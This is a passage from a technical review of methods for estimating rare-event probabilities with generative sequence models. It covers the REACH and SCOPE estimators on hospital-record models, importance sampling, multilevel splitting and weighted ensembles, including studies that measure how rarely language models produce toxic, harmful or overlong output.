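Q(x) = P(x) / [(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ)]

The average chance of getting through without the event, over all the futures that REACH might generate, is

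Σ Q(x) × (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ) = Σ P(x) = 1 − p

because the sum covers every future without the event. Subtracting from 1 gives E[R] = p.

The REACH formula works only if the program forbids the event while sampling. If the formula were applied to ordinary futures that stop at the event, it would average 0.0767 in the three-step example, slightly below the correct 0.0783. Solo and colleagues write that a 2025 paper by Amar and colleagues computes probabilities along simulated paths in a similar way but does not specify whether the event can occur on those paths. Solo and colleagues write that the estimator is biased if the event can occur on them.

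### Why REACH never has the higher variance

A program could count indirectly by generating an event-free future, as REACH does, and noting the hazard at each step. It would then toss a biased coin for every step, with the probability of "event" equal to that step's hazard. The result C is 1 if any coin lands on "event" and 0 otherwise.

For a given path, the chance that C is 1 is R. Over all paths, the chance is E[R] = p. So C behaves exactly like an ordinary count and has the same variance, p(1 − p). The law of total variance splits this into a part that comes from the path and a part that comes from the coins:

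p(1 − p) = Var(R) + E[R(1 − R)]

The last term cannot be negative, so Var(R) is at most p(1 − p). The two are equal only if every path makes the event either certain or impossible. Statisticians call this method Rao–Blackwellization. It replaces an estimate with its average given part of the data, here the path, and never increases the variance.

The imaginary coins also show that REACH has no more variance than SCOPE. An ordinary future ends, as far as SCOPE is concerned, at the first coin that lands on "event". The hazard at step t enters the sum only if all the earlier coins missed. For a given path, the average of S is therefore

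h₁ + (1 − h₁)h₂ + (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)h₃ + …

Each term is the chance that the event first happens at that step, so the terms add up to the chance that it happens at all, which is R. REACH is therefore the average of SCOPE given the path, so Var(R) ≤ Var(S). Solo and colleagues get the same result with a longer argument that compares the two estimators term by term.

All three estimators average p, so they share the same model error. REACH only gets close to p with fewer futures.

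### When SCOPE is worse than counting

SCOPE has no such guarantee against counting. Both have the same average, so for one future the difference between their variances is

Var(S) − Var(Y) = E[S²] − E[Y²] = E[S²] − p = E[S(S − 1)]

This cannot be positive if S never exceeds 1, but a sum of hazards can exceed 1. With three hazards of 0.5 and no event before the last step, SCOPE gives 1.5, while REACH gives 0.875. A developer could cap every sum at 1 to get a valid probability, but the estimator would then no longer be right on average.

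A high sum is more likely if the event is common. In simulations that Solo and colleagues ran with Markov chains, SCOPE's variance exceeded counting's once the event's probability passed about 80%. They also used a coin-toss example to prove that there is no probability below which SCOPE is always the better choice.

In their example, the model first draws A or B. After A, the future ends immediately. After B, the model tosses a fair coin up to three times, stopping at the first heads. The event is getting heads.

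| Tosses after B | Probability | Counting, squared | SCOPE | SCOPE, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Tails, heads | 1/4 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Tails, tails, heads | 1/8 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Tails, tails, tails | 1/8 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Average | | 0.875 | | 0.9375 |

SCOPE has the larger average square and therefore the larger variance. Making B rare does not help, because it shrinks both averages in the same proportion. If the model draws B once in a thousand futures, p is below 0.1%, and SCOPE's variance is still about 7% higher than counting's.

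Even REACH improves little on counting in this example. It gives 0.875 after every B and 0 after every A, so its variance is about 12% lower than that of counting. The event is rare because B is rare, and B still has to come up by chance in the samples.

SCOPE's weakness may rarely matter for health records. In tests on 43,047 patients with 100 futures each, Solo and colleagues found no future with a sum above 1.

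### Events that come with a warning

REACH improves most on counting when the event can happen at any step, and least when a recognisable warning comes before it. Solo and colleagues call this lack of warning spontaneity and measure it by E[R(1 − R)], the variance that REACH removes from one future.

The table compares three invented events, each with a probability of 1%. In two of them, the event can only follow a warning token.

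| How the event arises | One REACH future gives | Spontaneity | Relative error, K = 20 | Chance of an estimate of zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, steady hazard | 1% | 0.0099 | 0 | 0% |
| Warning in 2% of futures, then a 50% hazard | 50% or 0% | 0.0050 | 1.6 | 67% |
| Warning in 1.01% of futures, then a 99% hazard | 99% or 0% | 0.0001 | 2.2 | 82% |

For each of the three events, counting has a relative error of 2.2 and an 82% chance of giving an estimate of zero. REACH is exact for the steady hazard, somewhat better than counting for the 50% warning, and about the same as counting for the 99% warning. In general, if a rare event follows a single warning with probability h, REACH has about h times the variance of counting, so it needs about h times as many futures for the same accuracy.

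Real networks almost never give a token a probability of exactly zero, so futures without a warning would produce tiny estimates instead of zeros, which would break the ties between patients. Whether that improves the ranking depends on whether such small probabilities reflect anything the model has learned.

These tiny estimates can also look more precise than they are. For the event with the 50% warning, two-thirds of batches contain no warning, and all 20 futures in those batches give a risk close to zero. Because the spread is small, the sampling error looks very small too, although the estimate misses nearly all of the 1% risk. By the exact bound for zero hits, 20 futures without a warning show only that fewer than about 14% of all futures contain one.

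Solo and colleagues expect death to be fairly spontaneous and admission to intensive care much less so. A patient in hospital can die quite suddenly, so the death token keeps some probability at every step. Doctors admit patients to intensive care because of symptoms and test results, which should already be in the record. An earlier token can also signal the admission. In the format used for the larger experiment, moving a patient between departments produces one token for leaving and another for arriving, so the hazard of arriving in intensive care is probably close to zero until the program draws a token for leaving another department.

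### Death and intensive care in ETHOS

Solo and colleagues tested these predictions with ETHOS-ARES, the 2025 version of ETHOS. They sampled 100 futures for each patient, then found how many futures SCOPE and REACH needed to match the AUROC that counting achieved with all 100.

| | Death in hospital | Admission to intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases with the event | 1.85% | 15.44% |
| AUROC of counting, 100 futures | 0.925 | 0.924 |
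| Futures SCOPE needed to match it | 11 | 89 |
| Futures REACH needed to match it | 10 | 82 |
| Measured spontaneity | 0.0073 | 0.0058 |

For death, scoring a single future with either method ranked patients better than counting 40 futures did. For intensive care, counting needed five futures to rank patients better than a single scored future did.

The spontaneity of death is only 25% higher than that of intensive care, which seems too little to explain such different results. It is better to compare spontaneity with counting's variance, which is proportional to p(1 − p). If the model is roughly calibrated, the average of p(1 − p) is close to its Brier score, which was 0.015 for death and 0.066 for intensive care. By this estimate, REACH removes about half of counting's variance for death and only 9% for intensive care.

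With a 9% reduction in variance, about 91 futures would match 100, not far from the measured 82. But halving the variance for death should only halve the number of futures needed, and REACH cut it by 90%. The extra reduction probably comes from breaking ties. High-risk patients contribute most of the average variance, but the ties that lower AUROC are mostly among low-risk patients, and REACH gives each of them a different small risk estimate.

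The Brier scores fit this explanation, because ties do not affect them. With 10 or 11 futures, REACH and SCOPE ranked patients as well as counting did with 100, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate. Both had a Brier score of 0.016, compared with 0.015 for counting, though only SCOPE's difference was statistically significant.

These results may understate how much using the hazards reduces variance. The original ETHOS-ARES code leaves dropout on during generation, and Solo and colleagues kept it on for a fair comparison. Dropout is a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network, so it adds noise to every hazard. That noise can increase the variance of SCOPE and REACH, but not that of a count, which depends only on p.

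Generating fewer futures would greatly reduce computing time. With the original ETHOS-ARES code, generating 100 futures for each of the 43,047 patients would take about 1,537 chip-hours, eight times as long as training the model. Solo and colleagues' faster code reduced this to 165 chip-hours. With that code, generating 10 REACH futures per patient would take about 16 chip-hours.

### Eleven outcomes in two health systems

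For a broader test, Solo and colleagues converted the Boston records and those of the University of Chicago Medical Center to a common format with 1,385 tokens. For each outcome, they measured how many tokens per patient each method had to generate to come within 0.01 of the AUROC of counting with 100 futures. Counting itself could come that close with fewer than 100 futures.

The table gives six of the eleven outcomes for the Boston patients. A saving of 2 means the method needed half as many tokens as counting.

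| Outcome | Tokens for counting | Saving with SCOPE | Saving with REACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission to intensive care | 30,000 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Fast heart rate | 24,000 | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| Death in hospital | 33,000 | 5.5 | 5.1 |
| Very low blood sodium | 51,000 | 42.5 | 41.1 |
| Very high blood sodium | 51,000 | 85.0 | 83.3 |
| Very low potassium | 51,000 | 85.0 | 83.2 |

Across the eleven outcomes in Boston, the median saving was 2.5 times for SCOPE and 2.7 times for REACH. Across the ten in Chicago, the medians were 3.2 and 3.4. The means were much higher, about 21 in Boston and 11 in Chicago, because a few rare outcomes had very large savings. Savings just below 1, as for intensive care, are within the margin of error.

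For what appear to be the two rarest results in the table, very high sodium and very low potassium, one SCOPE future did as well as 85 counted ones. These figures are imprecise because few patients have such outcomes. In Boston, the 95% interval for very high sodium runs from 12 to 100 counted futures. In Chicago, the estimate for the same outcome was only 10, with an interval from 0.8 to 80.

The design also limits what we can learn from the largest savings. No method can use fewer than one future, so no saving can be much above 100. The baseline is also easy to match for a very rare event. For the invented diffuse event in the previous section, counting with 100 futures has an AUROC of 0.52, while exact probabilities would have 0.70. A method that only comes within 0.01 of 0.52 could show the same saving in tokens as one that comes very close to 0.70.

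### The cost of predicting many outcomes

Like counting, SCOPE can use one pool of ordinary futures for any number of outcomes. REACH needs futures that exclude one particular event, so eleven outcomes would seem to require eleven pools.

There is a cheaper way, which Solo and colleagues' cost formula reflects. An ordinary future without the event can serve as a REACH future unchanged. If the event does occur, the program can return to that step, draw a different token and complete the future with the event forbidden. Redrawing whenever the event comes up gives the other tokens exactly the rescaled probabilities that REACH requires. The average cost of one future is then

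M₁ + p × M₂

where M₁ is the length of an ordinary future, p is the share of futures with the event, and M₂ is the length of the new ending. In the Boston records, REACH raised the average from 599 tokens to 611 for very high sodium and to 641 for death. Each further outcome adds its own p × M₂, so ten rare outcomes cost little, while ten common ones could multiply the bill.

Another disadvantage of a shared pool, for both methods, is that it has to be large enough for the outcome that needs the most tokens. To predict all eleven outcomes in Boston to the same tolerance, counting needs about 51,000 tokens per patient, because of the rare sodium and potassium results. SCOPE needs very few tokens for those but still needs 36,000 to predict who will go on a ventilator. SCOPE therefore shrinks the pool by about 30%, much less than its median saving of 2.5 times suggests. A hospital that needs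 to predict only rare, spontaneous outcomes would save far more tokens.

### The same estimators in earlier work

Boyd and colleagues derived nearly all of REACH in 2022, in a paper that Solo and colleagues do not cite. They wanted to estimate the probability that an event first occurs at exactly step k. Their program also removes the event from the earlier steps and rescales the other probabilities. It then corrects for the altered sampling by weighting each path by its probability under the model divided by its probability under the restricted sampling.

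Removing the event at an earlier step j leaves a share 1 − hⱼ of the probability. At step k, the restriction allows only the event, which leaves hₖ. The weight is the product of these shares:

wₖ = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₖ₋₁) × hₖ

Boyd and colleagues point out that a path long enough for step k also contains everything needed for the earlier steps. One set of paths therefore gives an estimate for every k. Adding these estimates gives the probability that the event occurs by step n, and the sum simplifies because each weight is the difference between two neighbouring products:

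w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ) = R

With the hazards 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05, the weights are 0.0100, 0.0198 and 0.0485, which add up to REACH's 0.0783.

| | First-occurrence estimator (2022) | REACH (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity estimated | Chance that the event first occurs at step k | Chance that it occurs before the window closes |
| Sampling | Forbids the event before step k | Forbids the event throughout |
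| Result from one path | hₖ × (1 − h₁)…(1 − hₖ₋₁) | 1 − (1 − h₁)…(1 − hₙ) |
| End of the path | A chosen number of steps | A time limit or a closing token such as discharge |
| Event | One token or any of a set | One token |

Solo and colleagues write REACH as this sum of weights in their proof about SCOPE. They add the random stopping point that medical questions require, the comparison with SCOPE, and the tests on health records.

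Boyd and colleagues tested their method on the language model GPT-2, where the event was the end of a sentence up to 30 tokens ahead. For the same computation, their method had a sixth of the variance of counting. They also tested beam search, which keeps only the most likely partial paths and adds up their probabilities. The total is always too low because it leaves out every other path. For first occurrences four tokens ahead in GPT-2, the median error was 82% of p with beam search and 13% with event-avoiding sampling. On four models with much smaller vocabularies, a hybrid that adds up the most likely paths and samples from the rest was more accurate than either method alone.

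A follow-up paper, *Probabilistic Querying of Continuous-Time Event Sequences* (Boyd, Chang and colleagues, 2022), covers models that predict the exact time of each event. The hazard in these models is a rate λ(t), and the risk estimate is the average of 1 − exp(−∫λ(t)dt) over paths that avoid the event. REACH becomes this estimate when the steps are very short, because 1 − h is close to e^(−h) for small h.

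The follow-up also gives a shorter proof, which applies to REACH too, that the method's variance is never higher than that of counting. Because R is between 0 and 1, R² ≤ R, so E[R²] ≤ E[R] = p. Then Var(R) = E[R²] − p² ≤ p − p², which is the variance of a count. In tests on film reviews, online courses and shopping records, the variance was on average about 1,000 times lower than with counting.

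*Probabilistic Querying of Continuous-Time Event Sequences* also covers questions of the form "will A happen before B?", such as whether a patient will die before discharge. The program samples paths in which neither event is allowed to happen. Along each path, it adds up over time the rate of death multiplied by the chance that neither event has happened yet. If the path stops early, the chance that neither has happened by then is the gap between a lower and an upper bound on the answer. In tests, the researchers continued until the gap was at most 0.01. A version for health records could use the unfinished futures that counting has to drop, but the continuous-time method took much longer per path than counting.

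SCOPE also has a predecessor, the tower rule estimator from Boyd's 2024 dissertation, *On the Efficient Marginalization of Probabilistic Sequence Models*. The estimator adds up the hazard until the event occurs. Boyd warns that this sum has no upper limit and can be worse than counting, and suggests computing both estimates from the same samples and keeping the one with the lower measured variance.

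In one simulation, which estimated when a random process would leave a region it had entered, the tower rule was indeed sometimes less efficient than counting, while the counterpart of REACH never was. In another simulation, of a random walk that has to visit every point of a network, the tower rule sometimes appeared more efficient than the counterpart of REACH. The coin argument shows that this can't happen for a process that moves only by jumps, so noise in the measured variances probably explains the result.

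### Events that need more than one token

Solo and colleagues define SCOPE and REACH only for an event that a single token represents, a limitation that counting does not have.

If any of several tokens counts as the event, the hazard is the sum of their probabilities, and REACH can forbid them all. A definition such as "any of these fourteen surgery codes" therefore works, provided each code has its own token. Boyd and colleagues already allowed such sets of tokens in 2022. *Probabilistic Modeling for Sequences of Sets in Continuous-Time* (Chang, Boyd and Smyth, 2023) extended the continuous-time method to records in which several items can occur at the same moment, as when one hospital visit produces several diagnoses.

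Codes that span several tokens are harder to handle this way. ETHOS writes the diabetes code E11.65 as "E11" followed by "65". A developer could count the event as occurring when the code is complete, but its hazard would then be zero until "E11" appeared. The program would have to draw "E11" by chance, just as it has to draw the warning before a signalled event. Treating "E11" itself as the event avoids this, but the estimate then covers every form of type 2 diabetes.

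Event definitions with several conditions have the same problem. Boyd extends the estimators to events such as "the process has visited both A and B". Once the process has visited one of them, the first visit to the other is an ordinary first occurrence with its own hazard. A rule that requires two outpatient visits with the same diagnosis could be handled this way, but its hazard would be zero until the first of those visits. If that visit is rare, most sampled futures will still contribute nothing to the estimate.

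Some outcomes that seem to have no hazard can be restated in terms of an event that has one. For example, "still in hospital after seven days" means that the patient was not discharged within seven days, so a program can estimate the probability of discharge in that time and subtract it from 1. Other outcomes, such as the average number of visits in a year, are totals rather than single events, and sampling whole futures remains the natural way to estimate them.

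Solo and colleagues prove that a sampling scheme cannot have a lower variance than REACH if it changes only the event's own probability, leaves the relative probabilities of the other tokens the same, and corrects for the change afterwards. REACH already removes all the randomness in whether the event follows from a given path. The remaining randomness is in the path, so when the event depends on a rare earlier token, reducing the variance further requires changing how the program samples the tokens that lead up to the event.

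## Steering the samples towards the event

If an event depends on a rare earlier token, a program can generate that token more often than the model would, then correct the estimate for the change. Statisticians call this importance sampling, and REACH is a special case that changes only the event's own probability. Another method, called splitting, leaves the model's probabilities alone and makes extra copies of the futures that are moving towards the event. Both methods can estimate a one-in-a-million probability from a few thousand futures, but they can give worse estimates than counting if they steer the samples badly.

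### Weighting the hits

Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, describe importance sampling as a way to test autonomous systems that seldom fail. The program draws futures from a changed model, the proposal, under which the event is more common. Each hit then adds a weight to the total instead of 1. If P(x) is the probability of future x under the original model and Q(x) its probability under the proposal, the weight is

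w(x) = P(x) / Q(x)

The estimate is the sum of the hits' weights divided by K. It is right on average because Q cancels in the sum of Q(x) × P(x)/Q(x) over all futures with the event, which leaves p. This holds as long as the proposal can generate every future that contains the event.

Take a single step at which the event has a probability of 0.001, and a proposal that raises this to 0.5. Each hit has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. One sample therefore gives 0.002 half the time and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.001. Its variance is

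0.5 × 0.002² − 0.001² = 0.000001 = p²

so the relative variance with K samples is 1/K, compared with 999/K for counting. With 20 samples, the relative error falls from 7.1 to 0.22, and the chance of no hits falls from 98% to one in a million.

In practice, importance sampling is used for events that can happen by many routes over many steps, and the proposal has to make all of those routes more likely. Suppose the event has two routes, A and B, each with a probability of 0.05%. The table shows what happens when a proposal changes their probabilities by different amounts.

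| Chance of route A | Chance of route B | Weight of a hit by A | Weight of a hit by B | Relative variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% (original model) | 0.05% | 1 | 1 | 999/K |
| 25% | 25% | 0.002 | 0.002 | 1/K |
| 50% | 0.05% | 0.001 | 1 | about 500/K |
| 50% | 0.001% | 0.001 | 50 | about 25,000/K |

With the proposal in the last row, half of all futures contain the event, yet the relative variance is 25 times that of counting. In 99% of batches of 1,000 futures, no future takes route B. The estimates from those batches are all close to 0.05%, half the correct value, and nothing in the batches reveals that a route is missing. In the other 1%, each future that takes route B adds 5 percentage points to the estimate, though the true risk is only 0.1%.

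Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate these two sources of error. If r is the event's probability under the proposal, the relative variance is

(1/K) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

where D measures how unevenly the proposal raises the different routes, and is zero if it multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor. In the last row of the table, the (1 − r)/r term is only 1, and nearly all of the 25,000 comes from D.

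One safeguard is to draw half of the futures from the original model and weight each future by P(x) divided by the average of the two models' probabilities. No weight can then exceed 2. Corso and colleagues note that including the original model limits the worst-case variance. In the last row, it would cut the relative variance sharply, to about 980/K, which is still no better than counting.

### Weights over many steps

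The weight of a whole future is the product of the ratios at all its steps, so small changes at each step compound. Suppose every step is a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 55% and 45%, and the proposal swaps the two probabilities. Each step then multiplies the weight by either 0.82 or 1.22.

*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) derives the variance for exactly this kind of swap. Its subject is reinforcement learning, where researchers use the same weights to judge one decision rule from records of another. With probabilities a and 1 − a, the variance of the weight after n steps is

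Aⁿ − 1, where A = (a³ + (1 − a)³) / (a(1 − a))

For a = 0.55, A is 1.0404. The variance is 0.49 after 10 steps and 52 after 100. After 600 steps, about the length of an average future from the Boston records, it is 21 billion.

The average weight is exactly 1 at every length. But after 600 steps, half of the futures have a weight of six in a million or less, and the average depends on futures with enormous weights that no practical batch would include. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) proves that, under fairly mild conditions, the weighted estimate converges to zero as the sequences get longer, even though it is unbiased at every length.

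*Adaptive Reduced Multilevel Splitting* (Cérou, Héas and Rousset, 2023) gives a rule of thumb that the number of samples needed is roughly e raised to the relative entropy, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the target distribution's probabilities and the proposal's. Swapping 55% and 45% adds about 0.02 to the relative entropy at each step, or about 12 over 600 steps, so about 170,000 samples are needed. The rule also covers counting, where the target is the set of futures with the event, the relative entropy is ln(1/p), and the number of samples needed is roughly 1/p.

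A good proposal therefore keeps the original probabilities at most steps, since each such step multiplies the weight by 1. The error also does not always grow as steeply as in the swapping example. Boyd used importance sampling to estimate the probability of an event up to 100 steps ahead. The error generally rose with the number of steps but sometimes fell.

### The ideal proposal

The best possible proposal generates only futures that contain the event, and keeps their relative probabilities the same as in the original model:

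Q*(x) = P(x) / p

Every weight is then exactly p, and a single future gives the right answer. A program could build this proposal one token at a time. Corso and colleagues give the rule, which multiplies each token's probability by the factor by which that token changes the chance of the event:

Q*(token) = P(token) × v(after the token) / v(before the token)

Here v is the probability that the event eventually happens, given everything so far. Suppose the next token is a warning with a probability of 1%. The event follows a warning half the time and otherwise has a probability of 0.5%, so

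v(before the token) = 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.005 = 0.00995

The ideal proposal gives the warning a probability of 0.01 × 0.5 / 0.00995, or about 50%, and then makes the event certain whether or not the warning occurs. Every future it samples gets a weight of 0.00995.

Before the first token, however, v equals p. As Yang and colleagues point out, anyone who could calculate this proposal would already have solved the original problem. A developer could train a network to approximate v, but if p is one in a million, ordinary sampling yields only about one positive example per million futures. Practical methods therefore have to use some other signal to guide the sampling.

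### Splitting a small probability into larger ones

Splitting relies on the fact that a future often has to pass through several less extreme stages before it reaches the event. With five intermediate levels, L₁ to L₅,

p = P(L₁) × P(L₂ | L₁) × … × P(L₅ | L₄) × P(event | L₅)

A probability of one in a million could be the product of six factors of 0.1. The program starts 1,000 futures and stops each one if it reaches L₁. About 100 do. It copies these until it has 1,000 again, then continues every copy from the point where the original reached L₁. The copies diverge because the program draws new tokens for each. About 100 of them reach L₂, and the program repeats the process up to the event. The estimate is the product of the six observed shares.

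Some problems have no intermediate point from which to continue a copy of a sample. For these, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes discarding the samples below a level, copying the rest, and randomly changing the copies while keeping them above that level. Both versions belong to a family of methods called sequential Monte Carlo. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) describes the general idea as a chain of intermediate quantities, each of which ordinary sampling can estimate.

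If the samples at each level are independent, each share has a relative variance of 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009. For small values, the relative variance of a product is roughly the sum of those of its factors, so

relative error ≈ √(6 × 0.009) ≈ 0.23

With the same 6,000 samples, counting has a relative error of about 13, and more than 99% of batches contain no hits. Counting would need about 18.5 million samples to match the accuracy of splitting.

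The levels should be about equally hard to reach, as *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) shows. Five factors of 0.2 and one of about 0.003 still multiply to one in a million, but the relative error rises to 0.58. These probabilities aren't known beforehand, so programs usually set each level during the run, at the score that the best tenth of the current samples reach. In *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (2014), Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset prove that setting levels from the samples need not bias the estimate. Their proof assumes that every replacement is a fresh, independent draw from the futures above the level.

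The error of 0.23 also assumes that the copies are independent, but real copies are not, because they share a past. After six rounds of copying, most of the 1,000 futures may descend from a handful of the original ones, in which case the true error is larger.

### Measuring progress towards the event

To rank unfinished futures, the program needs a score that rises as the event gets closer. *On the Asymptotic Normality of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2018) shows that the best score is v, the unknown quantity that the ideal proposal also requires. With a very bad score, splitting can have a higher variance than counting, but the variance is still finite, which importance sampling does not guarantee. In practice, different scores can produce very different estimates of the same probability, according to *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015).

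A patient's test results worsen before organ failure, so a program could build a score from the latest readings. No useful score exists for a sudden death with a small, steady hazard, because every future without the event is equally close to it. Copying some of these futures and discarding others only adds noise. The copies also need enough time to diverge between the first sign and the event. *Bringing statistics to storylines* (2024) and *Rare event sampling for moving targets* (2025) found this to be a problem for short bursts of extreme weather.

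Yang and colleagues used a form of sequential Monte Carlo on the language model GPT-2 to estimate the probability that a particular rare token would appear. These probabilities ranged from one in a million to one in a billion. At each stage, the program looked two tokens ahead and copied the continuations in which the model gave the rare token a higher probability. Averaged over ten events, the method was 0.87 times as efficient as counting, because repeated copying left most continuations with the same few beginnings.

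Splitting complements REACH because it can make a rare warning sign common among the samples, which REACH cannot do. It doesn't help with the steady hazards that REACH handles exactly. A program could combine the two methods by splitting on the warning signs and adding up weighted hazards instead of hits.

### Importance sampling with a retrained language model

Yang and colleagues' main method, Iterative Unalignment, uses a slightly retrained copy of the language model as the proposal. Each training step makes the event more likely by raising a related quantity that varies smoothly, such as the average log-probability of the token in question. It also penalises the copy for next-token probabilities that differ from the original's, and the program strengthens this penalty if the importance weights become too uneven. After 300 steps with 128 samples each, the program stops training, draws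 fresh samples and weights those in which the event occurs.

The tests cover 319 events in GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). For most events, one chosen token has to appear within the next 10, 30 or 50 tokens. For others, three chosen words have to appear, or a simple classifier has to rate the text as profane. The reference probabilities go down to about one in a billion.

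Yang and colleagues consider an estimator accurate enough if 95% of its estimates are within a factor of ten of the reference. For ten GPT-2 events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, over 50 tokens, the retrained copy needed about 1,100 samples to meet this standard, while counting would need about 92 million. Training the copy takes about 18 minutes on an A100 chip, and including training reduces the saving from more than 80,000-fold to about 950-fold.

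The compute used for training matters much more for less extreme events. The next table gives the results for three words that had to appear in a fixed order within 10 tokens, again with a tolerance of a factor of ten. A saving below 1 means that counting took less compute.

| Words | Probability | Samples for counting | Samples after training | Saving in computing time, with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
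| the, was, and | 0.26% | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 |
| the, was, people | 0.010% | 28,999 | 256 | 0.42 |
| a, the, king | 0.0030% | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4 |
| the, was, village | 0.00058% | 521,040 | 512 | 7.6 |
| the, was, connect | 0.00013% | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 |

At this tolerance, training reduces the total computation only if the probability is below about one in 10,000. Many of the medical risks discussed so far are higher than that. The retrained copy compares better at a stricter tolerance, because counting then needs many more samples while training takes the same amount of computation.

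The largest saving, before counting training, was 2,090-fold when the three words had to appear in a fixed order and 196-fold when they could appear in any order. When any order is allowed, the proposal has to raise the probability of every possible order, which is a larger version of the problem with routes A and B.

The reference probabilities for single tokens also show how well a simpler method works. Yang and colleagues computed them by applying the same estimator as SCOPE to about a million ordinary continuations. For the rarest GPT-2 event over 50 tokens, which has a probability of four in a billion, the standard error of the reference is 0.74%. With 1,000 continuations it would be about 24%, without any training. With 128 samples from the retrained copies, 95% of estimates for events this rare were accurate to within a factor of about 15.

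Yang and colleagues chose single tokens because the answers are easy to verify, and they deliberately did not let the competing methods use the step-by-step probabilities. Importance sampling is more valuable for an event that no single token represents, such as a high profanity score. For 10-token texts and the strictest cutoff, it needed 64 samples with GPT-2, while counting needed 34,858. But this event, with a probability of about 0.009%, is common enough that training alone takes longer than counting, according to the measured timings. So the tests show the largest savings in computing time on events that SCOPE could also handle.

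Using a factor of ten instead of the usual squared error matters because an estimator that misses almost every route to the event can have a smaller squared error than counting, as can the program that always answers 0%. For one token with a probability of about one in ten billion, the retrained copy showed its greatest improvement in squared error, although its estimates were the worst in the comparison and nearly all too low.

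### Weighted ensembles

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) steer the samples without retraining the model. Their program uses the original model to generate many continuations in parallel and pauses them at intervals. At each pause, it sorts the continuations into groups, gives each group roughly the same number of continuations, and divides the group's total weight equally among them.

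Suppose 10 of 1,000 unfinished continuations look promising and 990 look ordinary, and each has a weight of 0.001. After the pause, each group has 500. Each promising continuation then has a weight of 0.01/500 = 0.00002, and each ordinary one has a weight of 0.99/500 = 0.00198. If one promising continuation ends in the event, the estimate is 0.002%, while the smallest non-zero estimate from counting 1,000 continuations would be 0.1%.

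Even badly chosen groups can't bias the estimate, because copying never changes a group's total weight. The choice of groups does affect the variance, which is lowest when the continuations in each group have similar chances of reaching the event. Liu and colleagues group continuations by the model's internal activations at first, and later by a classifier's score for the text so far.

In one test, a small model continued a children's story, and the event was a classifier rating the result as toxic. The reference probability was 1.24 in 100,000. Each run used 14,336 continuations, so counting would yield an average of 0.18 hits per run. The table gives the efficiency relative to counting, where 2 means half as many samples would be enough.

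| How the program formed groups | Relative efficiency |
|---|---|
| Activations from layer 4, then the classifier's score | 2.16 |
| Activations from layer 3, then the classifier's score | 1.01 |
| Classifier's score throughout | 0.38 |
| At random | 0.18 |

The best version still has a relative error of about 1.6 per run, compared with 2.4 for counting. About 3% of its estimates were zero, compared with the 84% expected from counting. As with REACH, having fewer zeros could improve a ranking more than the modest fall in variance suggests.

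Liu and colleagues also report that the best versions' average estimates were within 5% of the reference, but the reference is too uncertain to support such a fine comparison. It comes from about a million ordinary samples with only 13 hits, so its relative error is about 28%.

A second test used larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B, and events in which a classifier rated an answer as harmful. Each estimate used 1,024 samples. For the rarest of the three categories reported for Llama, with a reference probability of 0.25%, the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.07 percentage points, less than half the 0.16 points that the formula gives for counting. For the other two, with probabilities of 2.6% and 3.8%, the standard deviations were 0.52 and 0.76 points, no better than the 0.50 and 0.60 expected from counting. The measured standard deviations are rough because they come from only five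 runs, but they suggest that weighted ensembles are worth using only when the event is quite rare.

### Splitting over prompts

In both of those studies, the prompt is fixed and the randomness comes from sampling the continuation. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) instead ask what share of prompts leads to an extreme response. Their method, RARETRAP, draws random strings of 40 tokens from a fixed distribution and sends them to a model. The events are a response of at least 20,000 tokens and a response that consists almost entirely of repetition. Most of the tests use a setting that gives each prompt only one possible response, so p is a probability over prompts rather than sampled futures, but the arithmetic of splitting is the same.

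The length of the response is a ready-made measure of progress. In a run with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a commercial model, the program started with 1,000 prompts and found that the top tenth produced at least 878 tokens. It made small changes to those prompts to get a new set of 1,000 above that level, and the top tenth of these reached 1,719 tokens. The next level was 8,118 tokens. Of the prompts above it, 33.5% led to at least 20,000 tokens, so the estimate is

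0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.0335%

This took 3,700 queries, because each new set keeps 100 prompts from the previous one and needs 900 new responses. Counting with 3,700 queries would find 1.2 such responses on average, with a relative error of 0.9. The idealised relative error of splitting is 0.17, but the real error is larger because the changed prompts resemble the ones they came from.

For GPT-5.4, the estimate was 1.3%, and the same calculation gives a relative error of 0.12 for splitting and 0.20 for counting. Of the 40 tests on ten open-weight models, 16 needed no splitting because at least a tenth of the first 200 prompts led to the event. The smallest estimate across the 40 tests was 0.04%.

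Eshra and colleagues checked four of these combinations of model and event against ordinary sampling. The average of five runs fell inside the 95% interval each time. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these checks covered, and warn that ties between responses of equal length can bias the estimates.

The estimates also depend heavily on how the program generates its random prompts. For one model, changing the distribution of prompts moved the estimated chance of an overlong response from 55% to 0.9%. Neither figure is the rate real users would see, because they don't type random strings of tokens. This problem doesn't arise with health records, because the history is a real patient's and only the future is random.

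### The loss of a shared pool

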